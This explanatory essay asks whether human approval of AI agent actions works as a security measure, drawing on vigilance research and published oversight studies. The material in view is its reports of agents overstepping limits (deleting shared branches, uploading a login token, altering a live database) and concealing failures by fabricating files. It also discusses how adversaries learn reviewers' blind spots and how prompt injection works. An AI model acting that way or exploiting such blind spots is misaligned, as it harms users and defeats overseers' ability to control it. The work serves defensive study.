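# Can human oversight be relied on as a security measure against AI systems?

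## What does it mean to use people as a security measure?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which a person monitors, approves, corrects or stops what an AI system does. Companies and legislators rely heavily on it for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. In a typical case, an engineer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel copies of a program in which people try out changes. The engineer is thinking only of the copies on their laptop, but the agent lists the branches on the server that the whole team shares, picks out those whose names fit a pattern, and writes one command to delete them. Before running the command, the agent shows it to the engineer and waits for them to allow or refuse it.

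Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the AI developer's internal log. In one, an agent deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to alter a live database.

The message on the engineer's screen is an approval prompt. It puts a human in the loop, in the strict sense that the agent cannot take the action until a person agrees. (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the phrase more widely, for anyone who gives a system feedback, checks its output or labels its data.) What the engineer is there to prevent depends on why the agent proposed something dangerous, and Anthropic distinguishes four reasons:

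- Overeagerness: the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it came across.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, and treats a shared resource as a private test copy.
- Prompt injection: an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page, and the agent follows them in place of the user's.
- Misalignment: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

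Refusing the command works equally well in all four cases, but the engineer's ability to notice that it should be refused varies, because only some of these dangers come from a source that takes the engineer into account.

### Errors and adversaries

An attacker looks for the engineer's blind spots, which sets an attack apart from an accident such as a misread instruction. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use this difference to define safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and security as resilience against intentional attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if his number differs from hers, noise has damaged the message. The checksum does not protect against Eve, who alters the text on purpose and can compute a new checksum to match. To detect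 her changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key Eve does not have.

Like a checksum, an engineer who skims approval prompts for commands that look wrong can catch many accidents. This check is weaker against an adversary, who will take care to make the command look right.

That adversary may be an outsider who steers the agent, a dishonest employee, or the AI system itself. The AI system does not fit easily into the scheme of Lin and colleagues, who class misaligned objectives under safety because nobody intended the harm. But for a guard, where a danger comes from matters less than whether it adapts. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent able to predict what its overseer will not inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly, and they cite work in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. A system that behaves this way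 poses a security problem whatever its developers intended. Official guidance does not always cover such systems. The controls for agents in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work exactly as engineered while pursuing misaligned goals.

### Where people stand guard

People currently guard against serious harm from AI systems in three roles. The most familiar role, approving an AI agent's actions when prompted, usually falls to an engineer and is shrinking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company began in August 2026 to replace those prompts with an automated check on most of its subscription plans. However, the program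 returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises customers to review the agent's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

People can also review finished work before it takes effect. Programmers bundle their changes into a pull request, a proposal that a colleague accepts or rejects before the changes join the shared program. Nuro, one of the companies Anthropic describes, has agents do research overnight and hand over finished pull requests for review by morning. The reviewer sees how the steps fit together, which someone approving single commands may not, but has a night's work to read.

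The remaining post is controlling who can access the model. The most important thing to protect there is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Lin and colleagues list weights among the assets that security must protect, and malicious insiders (people with legitimate access who harm the organisation that trusted them) among the adversaries. The people who control access therefore have to guard against their colleagues as well as outsiders and the AI. Their post also affects the other two, because someone with privileged access (permission to change what ordinary users cannot) may be able to switch off the approval prompts.

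### Three claims against the human guard

The argument that people make imperfect guards consists of three separate claims:

1. People overlook danger, above all when they answer many prompts and nearly all of them are harmless.
2. People give way to persuasion and deception. Security specialists call the deliberate use of this weakness social engineering.
3. People can be disloyal, or act under coercion.

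The claims are worth keeping apart because each needs its own evidence and its own remedy. For example, a rest break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it won't help if the reviewer has been bribed.

*Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, reaches a similar division by asking what an overseer needs. It takes four requirements from earlier research: knowledge of the system and of what an intervention will do, the power to intervene, control over one's own actions, and the right intentions. Fatigue weakens an overseer's self-control, and a threat removes it because somebody else then steers the overseer's decisions. A malicious actor hired as an overseer lacks the right intentions from the start, and poor working conditions can erode them in someone who had them. The paper also concludes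 that each overseer is a new point of attack, which advocates of oversight tend to miss. When a company adds an approver, an attacker has another person to deceive, bribe or threaten.

The power to intervene belongs under none of the three claims. Where it is missing, the fault lies with whoever designed the post.

Speakers raised doubts of this kind in June and July 2024, at four workshops of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The trade publication TechTarget covered them under the headline *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say*, but the proceedings, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), are more measured and more useful. In the chapter *Safety in Context*, Missy Cummings of George Mason University described people who could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. David Bates of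 Harvard worried that people will watch AI less closely as its accuracy improves. Melissa Valentine of Stanford cited a study in which, as automation spread, fewer people had the experience to judge when and how to step in. In *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight*, Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, added that users see little of how a system works and need training to know when to override it.

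This evidence consists of experts' judgements and single cases, mostly from medicine, transport and office work, and it mainly concerns the claim that people overlook things. There is less evidence on misplaced trust. According to TechTarget, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind asked whether people trust a system more when it talks like a human, but left this as a question for research. On disloyalty, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University remarked that someone whose feelings an AI system has hurt may sabotage it or work around it. The workshops make a fair case that human oversight is a weak safety check, but judging how well it works against an adversary requires a different kind of evidence.

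### The case for people

The engineer knows something that no automated check can look up, namely what "clean up old branches" was supposed to mean. When Anthropic studied dangerous actions that its automated check had let through, it found that in most of them the check had recognised the danger. The mistake lay in judging whether the user had consented. A user had said "clean up the PR", for example, and the check took this to cover overwriting the project's history. The person who gave the instruction can settle such a question from memory. People also use their judgement when the question suits it: according to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans that the agent lays before them, against 3% of requests to permit a single action. (Rejecting a plan often means wanting different work, of course, and need not mean that anyone spotted a danger.)

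A more general argument is that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and testing before release will always leave gaps. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that someone has to judge the agent's conduct while it runs. They severely criticise oversight as companies now practise it, and insist that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, but they recommend keeping the overseer and redesigning the job.

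Another reason to involve people is accountability. Nobody can hold an AI system legally or morally responsible, so a person has to answer for the decision. Digi.no's *Menneskelig kontroll av KI* ("Human control of AI"), an opinion piece in Norwegian, explains this reasoning, then questions how much control that person really has. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* makes accountability a technical requirement by calling for cryptographic proof that a particular human approved a particular high-stakes action. Its author works for Yubico, which makes security keys, but the point holds regardless. A thief who steals an agent's credentials cannot use them alone to complete a step that requires a named person's key.

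Lastly, people and machines fail differently. Hidden text that hijacks an agent does not hijack the engineer who reads the resulting command. Machines can be persuaded too, so Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from its automated check to prevent the agent from arguing the check into a bad decision. Adding a human guard to an automated one helps to the extent that the two miss different things, which can only be determined by measurement.

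Experts still disagree about how much human involvement is worth paying for. At the closing workshop, which the National Academies published as *Designing Paths Forward*, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted humans to control AI at all times. Ravi Parikh of the University of Pennsylvania disagreed. He thought that autonomous systems could bring significant benefits if experts informed their design and fitted them to their purpose. Part of the disagreement is about cost. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Human involvement may even do harm in some work. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, give the example of software that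 corrects colour and noise in photographs by objective criteria, where continuous human intervention would probably add errors.

### Measuring a guard

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 are harmless. A reviewer stops 8 of the dangerous actions and lets 2 through, so the catch rate is 80% and the miss rate is 20%. These two rates always add up to 100%. The reviewer also rejects 99 of the harmless actions, so the false refusal rate is 10%.

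| | Allowed | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 891 | 99 | 990 |

Only 8 of the 107 refusals were warranted, as is normal when looking for something rare. So many false refusals put pressure on the reviewer to refuse less. A reviewer who approved everything would be right 990 times out of 1,000 but have a catch rate of zero. One who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate, but the agent would do no work. Judging a reviewer therefore takes both the catch rate and the false refusal rate, because neither the share of correct answers nor the catch rate is enough alone.

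A reviewer's catch rate on accidents is a poor guide to their performance against an attacker, who can try repeatedly and learn what the reviewer misses. If each dangerous attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes five attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The misses may also follow a pattern. For example, the reviewer might mainly miss deletions that look like tidying up. An attacker who learns this will propose only such deletions, and the reviewer's catch rate against that attacker may be close to zero.

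### What "relied on" can mean

If a person who misses 20% of dangerous actions is the only barrier, one in five of those actions takes effect. A higher miss rate is acceptable when the person is one of several barriers. Two barriers that each miss 20% will together miss 4% if they fail independently, and up to 20% if they fail on the same actions.

Plans for safe AI do not always make clear how much they depend on people. In a published safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. One premise was that ordinary oversight of employees stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging the company, so an AI system would need to be as stealthy as those humans to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026),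 written by outside reviewers, found no case studies or measurements behind this premise and judged it an intuitive analogy. It also gave counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, an erroneous software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In each case, a single change passed ordinary controls without any stealth. Both were accidents, so strictly they count against oversight only as a safety check, but it is hard to see why the same controls would work better against someone who meant harm.

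Relying on people for accountability is different, because it does not require a high catch rate. The Business Times acknowledges that a bank may keep a checkpoint for audit even if the person there seldom intervenes. A recorded approval helps investigators afterwards and may deter an employee who fears discovery. It will do little to deter a foreign intelligence service, or an AI system that no court can punish. Givens warned at the workshops, according to TechTarget, that the human in the loop "cannot become a fig leaf" that spares the designers of AI tools from answering for them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), approval is largely a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the right to intervene, and a practical way to change what happens. Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp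 decisions* that the person must also be able to stop the work without penalty, or nobody will stop it.

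## Why do people stop noticing danger?

An overseer who knows the work, wants to do it well and has the authority to stop the agent can still let a dangerous action through. Psychologists have studied these lapses since the Second World War, mostly in people who watch radar screens, fly aircraft or search X-ray images. Very little of that research involved AI agents, so its results apply only where the overseer's task resembles the one tested.

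### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips as the hours passed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his "clock test" of 1948, people watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later experiments, the whole decline often took only 20 to 35 minutes.

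Effort does not seem to prevent the decline in attention. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, recounts that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on results, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such tasks, separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from the background) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report one). In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion rises during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity falls. A third possibility is that observers spend part of the watch looking or thinking elsewhere. An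 overseer whose criterion has risen may still notice that a command looks odd but let it pass.

The clock test most closely resembles oversight in which a person watches an agent's actions scroll past and must step in unasked. It is less like answering approval prompts, because a prompt stays on screen until someone answers it, while the clock's double step is gone in a moment. In the same research, observers also did worse when harmless events came faster, even if the proportion of signals stayed the same. That result applies more widely, including to an engineer who runs several agents at once and therefore gets more harmless prompts per hour.

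### Rare dangers

A baggage screener's task is closer to answering prompts, because the image stays on the screen until the screener decides. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) imitated that task to test whether rarity alone causes misses. Observers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also answered "no" much faster when tools were rare. The paper proposes that each correct "no" encourages a quicker one, until people stop searching before they would normally have found the tool.

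Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, offered a different explanation. They gave 20 young adults a similar search and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of tools when half the images contained one, and 31% when 2% did. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed many of the tools they failed to report, but had pressed "no" out of habit before they could stop themselves. Later experiments found that the rarity effect persists in harder searches, for guns and knives in realistic baggage images, even when people can correct themselves. Even where Fleck and Mitroff's explanation holds, an engineer who clicks "allow" and notices the mistake a second later may already have lost the branches.

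Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancers at about 1% of what the radiologists saw. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, but that should have made them more careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

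Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, attributes much of the effect to a shift in criterion: when targets are rare, people miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms. A calculation shows why this shift is so natural. Suppose each prompt gives the overseer an impression of danger, which averages 0 for harmless actions and 2 for dangerous ones and varies around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. If a share *p* of all actions is dangerous, the overseer makes the fewest mistakes by refusing whenever the impression exceeds

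1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

With *p* at 50%, this threshold is 1, and the overseer misses 16% of dangerous actions. With *p* at 1%, it rises to about 3.3, and the overseer answers fewer than 1% of prompts wrongly but misses 90% of dangerous actions. The formula treats a miss as no worse than a needless refusal, although a miss is worse when the overseer's job is security. Even so, anyone who adjusts their threshold according to how often they are right will drift toward the higher one.

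A particular kind of danger may be far rarer than danger in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. By the same logic, an engineer who regularly catches careless deletions could overlook the first upload of a login token.

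Rarity does not always raise the miss rate. It had no such effect, even among novices, in a search of medical images described in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, perhaps because the search was easy. A plainly destructive command may therefore stand out however rare it is. But when rarity does make people miss more, they have little voluntary control over it, as Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains. Miss rates stayed relatively high even when Wolfe's group penalised observers for answering too fast.

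### Deference to the machine

A baggage screener searches unaided, but an engineer usually has the agent's own account of what it is about to do. This makes automation bias a risk, which is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when other evidence contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Over eight short flights they steered, followed a map and watched gauges, and had to respond to 100 events. One group had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students who never had the aid. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the aid 3.92 times on average (65%), although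 they knew that the instruments were always right and the aid was not.

Too much trust in the aid does not explain this result, because the students thought it gave correct advice 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation that looked only at total scores would keep the aid and have no reason to suspect that its staff now missed far more of the events the aid failed to announce.

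Drivers can defer to a machine in much the same way. In a Volvo experiment cited in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

The students could check the aid's advice against their instruments, and the drivers could see the road. Someone who oversees an AI agent may have to look for independent evidence, and often relies on a shortcut instead. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

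### Skills that go unused

An overseer who notices something wrong must still work out what it is. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined this problem in industrial plants where computers were taking over from human operators, and observed that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. The operator's remaining jobs are to monitor the system and to take over (or call someone more experienced) when it fails. Bainbridge noted that taking over requires manual skill and diagnosing the fault requires cognitive skill. Skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice by the time the system fails.

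A machine that almost never breaks down leaves its supervisor unprepared, because the supervisor doesn't get the practice that frequent breakdowns would give. The psychologist James Reason made this point about manual control, in a passage that Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) quotes. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports research suggesting that pilots who rely too heavily on cockpit automation can also lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations.

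Bainbridge's point about cognitive skill is the relevant one here, because refusing an agent's command takes only a click. To stop an agent from deleting shared branches, an engineer has to notice that the pattern in its command also matches branches that colleagues need. Someone who has not managed branches by hand for a year may miss this, and a newcomer who has always left such work to agents may never have learned to spot it.

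### The price of a refusal

A competent overseer who suspects danger may still have reasons to approve. The engineer who asked for the old branches to be deleted wants the job finished. Refusing means reading further, explaining the problem and waiting for another attempt. If approval is a mistake, the damage comes later and largely affects other people.

Suppose a needless refusal wastes 5 minutes of work and a destructive action wastes 1,000. The team as a whole is better off if the engineer refuses whenever the chance of destruction exceeds 5/(5 + 1,000), or about 0.5%. If the engineer bears the whole delay but only a tenth of the damage, refusing is better for the engineer only when the chance exceeds 5/(5 + 100), or about 4.8%. The engineer will then approve an action with a 2% chance of destroying the branches, even after judging the risk correctly.

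Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that the same incentive exists in government offices, where scarce time, productivity targets and approval from superiors make it rational for officials to accept what the system proposes. He gives no figures for the effect. Fear of blame might discourage officials from accepting so readily, since organisations are tempted to hold the person who gave final approval responsible. But every refusal causes a delay, and officials are blamed only if something fails and somebody traces the failure back to them.

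Agents also give people more to review. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, so a few experienced people have to review the agents' extra output. The Straits Times mentions an eight-month study of a US technology company in which higher productivity from generative AI came with mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions.

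### How the effects reinforce one another

Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny that comes from answering many approval prompts, nearly all of them harmless. Even a well-rested overseer can suffer from it, because a reliable agent also triggers most of the other effects that make people less watchful.

Suppose a reviewer catches 8 of the 10 dangerous actions among every 1,000 that an agent proposes, and also refuses 10% of the harmless ones. Developers then improve the agent so that only 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. If the reviewer's catch rate stayed at 80%, the number of dangerous actions taking effect would fall from 2 per 1,000 to 0.2. However, the reviewer now sees dangerous actions a tenth as often, finds the agent right almost every time and gets less practice at diagnosing faults. Fewer than 1 in 100 refusals are now warranted, so colleagues have better grounds to complain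 about delays. If these changes cut the catch rate to 40%, 0.6 dangerous actions per 1,000 will take effect instead of 0.2.

That is still a clear improvement on 2. When accidents are the only danger, a better agent with a less careful reviewer can be safer overall, much as Skitka's students scored higher overall with an aid that made them less watchful. But an attacker using prompt injection does not wait for accidents to become common again, and neither would a misaligned AI system. If such an adversary gets the agent to propose a harmful action, the chance that the reviewer lets it through has risen from 20% to 60% because of the agent's good record.

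The fall to 40% is an assumption. Mackworth, Wolfe and Skitka studied the effects separately, so their results do not show how large the combined effect is. Adding up the separate effects would probably overstate it, because they overlap. For example, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline in detection over a watch often reflects observers becoming less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they learn how rare signals are. In that case, part of the decline would be the rarity effect.

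### Does overseeing agents erode the ability to oversee them?

A break can restore attention, and a burst of practice in which targets are common can temporarily offset the effect of their rarity. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of AI agents does more lasting damage by wearing down the abilities that oversight requires. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has several steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

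One possible explanation is that supervising an agent is too demanding. Users must pursue their own goal while tracking the agent's plan, its tools and the consequences of each action, often faster than anyone can read. The study that recorded working developers' shortcuts supports this fairly directly. It found that developers became mentally distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. The study describes how developers oversee agents now, but doesn't establish that they used to do it better.

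Mitchell and colleagues cite measurements from other kinds of work to support their claim that skills decline with use of AI. One source is an observational study of doctors at several medical centres who performed colonoscopies after exposure to AI. Like overseers, these doctors search images for abnormalities, but an observational study cannot easily rule out other causes of a decline. Another study recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about whether they could spot a dangerous command. Spatola's research is closer to oversight in one respect, because it examined how well people detect errors. He found that systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and that this reliance later made people worse at detecting even obvious errors.

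Applying these findings to people who oversee AI agents relies on an analogy with Bainbridge's plant operators, which is plausible but imperfect. The operators lost the skill of controlling the plant by hand because they stopped doing it. An engineer whose agent writes all the code also loses practice in writing, but reviewing the code gives them practice in reading it, which is the skill oversight needs. Whether engineers can still judge code well after they stop writing it is an open question. On this point, Mitchell and colleagues draw on accounts by developers who find the work stultifying, which are evidence of boredom more than of lost skill.

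The last step is the most speculative and, for security, the most worrying. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, and may count approval as success. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Such proposals would make the next overseer less careful, and the cycle would repeat without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, but no case of an agent that learned to exploit tired reviewers.

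One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that evaluating search results is different from having to authorise an agent's actions while its plan is unfolding. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to doubt that people will adapt easily, but they don't establish how much skill people will lose in the meantime. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same overseers through months of work with agents and repeatedly test how many dangerous actions they catch. Mitchell and colleagues also call for more empirical research on how these abilities decline in practice.

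## How often do people catch a dangerous action by an AI agent?

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of how often people refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were in a coding study and worked in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

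Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, which is a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the automated check in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person approved, while people refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
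| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The fall could reflect approval fatigue, or the late group may have contained more hasty people from the start, since testers who click through prompts reach the fiftieth sooner than those who read them. The figures can distinguish these explanations only if the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. Either way, fatigue accounts for a small part of the misses, because even fresh testers let about 83% of the commands through.

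Rarity does not seem to explain the rest. Observers in Wolfe's searches missed about 30% of rare tools, but finding tools was their task. Anthropic's testers were trying to get code written, and the prompts interrupted them.

### Which way the test may err

The testers had no stake in the code. Deleting a database in a test environment hurts nobody, and testers who are paid for a session have a reason to finish it. Both facts probably lowered the catch rate, so engineers guarding their own systems might well refuse more often than 13.6% of the time. It is hard to say how much more often, because engineers also face deadlines and are familiar with their own projects, and both make people less careful.

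The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. People usually take more care when observed, which would raise the catch rate, but these testers had good reason to think the evaluation was about their coding. Hiding the purpose was the right choice for a study of ordinary use, because if the vendor had announced it, the testers would have looked for the planted command and caught it more often. Someone whose only job is to review would also be looking for such commands, so 13.6% is weak evidence about how that person would perform.

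Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made its classifier the default, and it had an interest in showing a wide gap between the classifier and people. Using "clearly dangerous" commands made the test easier for both, since more people would also have missed a deletion that looked like tidying up. But it probably helped the classifier more. The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for and with a list of more than twenty kinds of forbidden action, and a command swapped in from outside is unlikely to match anything the user asked for.

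Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which is needed for the comparison. In ordinary work, Claude Code users refuse 3% of all requests to permit a single action. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they refused clearly dangerous ones only slightly more often (5%) late in a session.

These doubts affect the size of the gap more than its direction, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. Simon Willison, an independent developer who often writes about the security of AI agents, agreed the day after publication that approval fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts. He also noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

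That claim rests on a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier running. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. The test included no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether the classifier resists prompt injection better than a person does.

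### What the classifier misses

The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. In its earlier report, Anthropic tried it on 52 overeager actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangers that nobody noticed, and some cases are in it because a person caught them, so it cannot be used to tell whether people or the classifier catch more.

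Anthropic deliberately accepted part of the 17% miss rate in order to block fewer harmless actions. The classifier's quick first pass, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking, missed only 6.6% of the real overeager actions, but it also flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. A slower second pass re-examines whatever the first one flags. It cut the false refusal rate to 0.4%, but it also let through some of the dangerous actions that the first pass had caught.

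Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier in response to tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

An independent test found much larger gaps. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, scope or risk of the work was not. They judged 253 actions that changed something and found that the classifier had let through 81% of those it should have blocked. One reason is that it does not examine edits to files inside the project, which made up 37% of the actions. Among the 160 actions it did examine, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues stress that they made their cases deliberately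 hard and that the result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They ran the test in the spring, before Anthropic's later improvements.

People should have an advantage over the classifier on ambiguous requests like these. Ji and colleagues did not test people on their cases, so their results do not show how much of that advantage remains when a person answers prompts all day.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

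Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests for permission to take individual actions, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier report. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate isn't proof, because nearly all the requests are harmless and should be approved.

If 1 request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, which is more than real users do. A reviewer who refuses 80% of the dangerous requests and 2.2% of the harmless ones would approve 97% overall. Someone who refuses 3% of requests at random, without reading them, would have the same approval rate but would catch only 3% of the dangerous requests.

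OpenAI's equivalent of the classifier shows that a very high approval rate and good detection can go together. It approved 99.1% of the real requests that OpenAI's coding agents made to act outside their sandbox, a closed-off area in which an agent can do little harm, and refused 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

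The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or the agents may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing.

People also exercise control at other points, most visibly by rejecting 39% of the agent's plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study in which experienced users let the agent work without approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. That may be a sensible use of limited attention, but it offers little protection against a single command that immediately destroys something.

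Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of how they regard them than the approval rate is. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Such sessions don't affect the approval rate, because users see no prompts to approve or refuse.

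### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm in manually approved sessions with the harm in sessions that used the classifier. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and included only accounts whose owners had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. At 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

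These figures are shares of flagged sessions, and the comparison could reverse across all sessions. Anthropic did not publish how often its safety systems flagged each kind of session. If they had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of sessions with the classifier, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all sessions with the classifier. Manual approval would have the lower rate whenever flags were more than about 2.6 times as common with the classifier.

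Users had also chosen their own mode, which makes the groups hard to compare. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved more work on live systems, where serious harm is easier to cause. But agents work for longer stretches with the classifier, so they have more opportunities to do harm in each session, which makes the classifier's lower figure more impressive. The comparison is consistent with the result of the experiment with testers but could not establish that result alone.

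### When reviewing is the whole task

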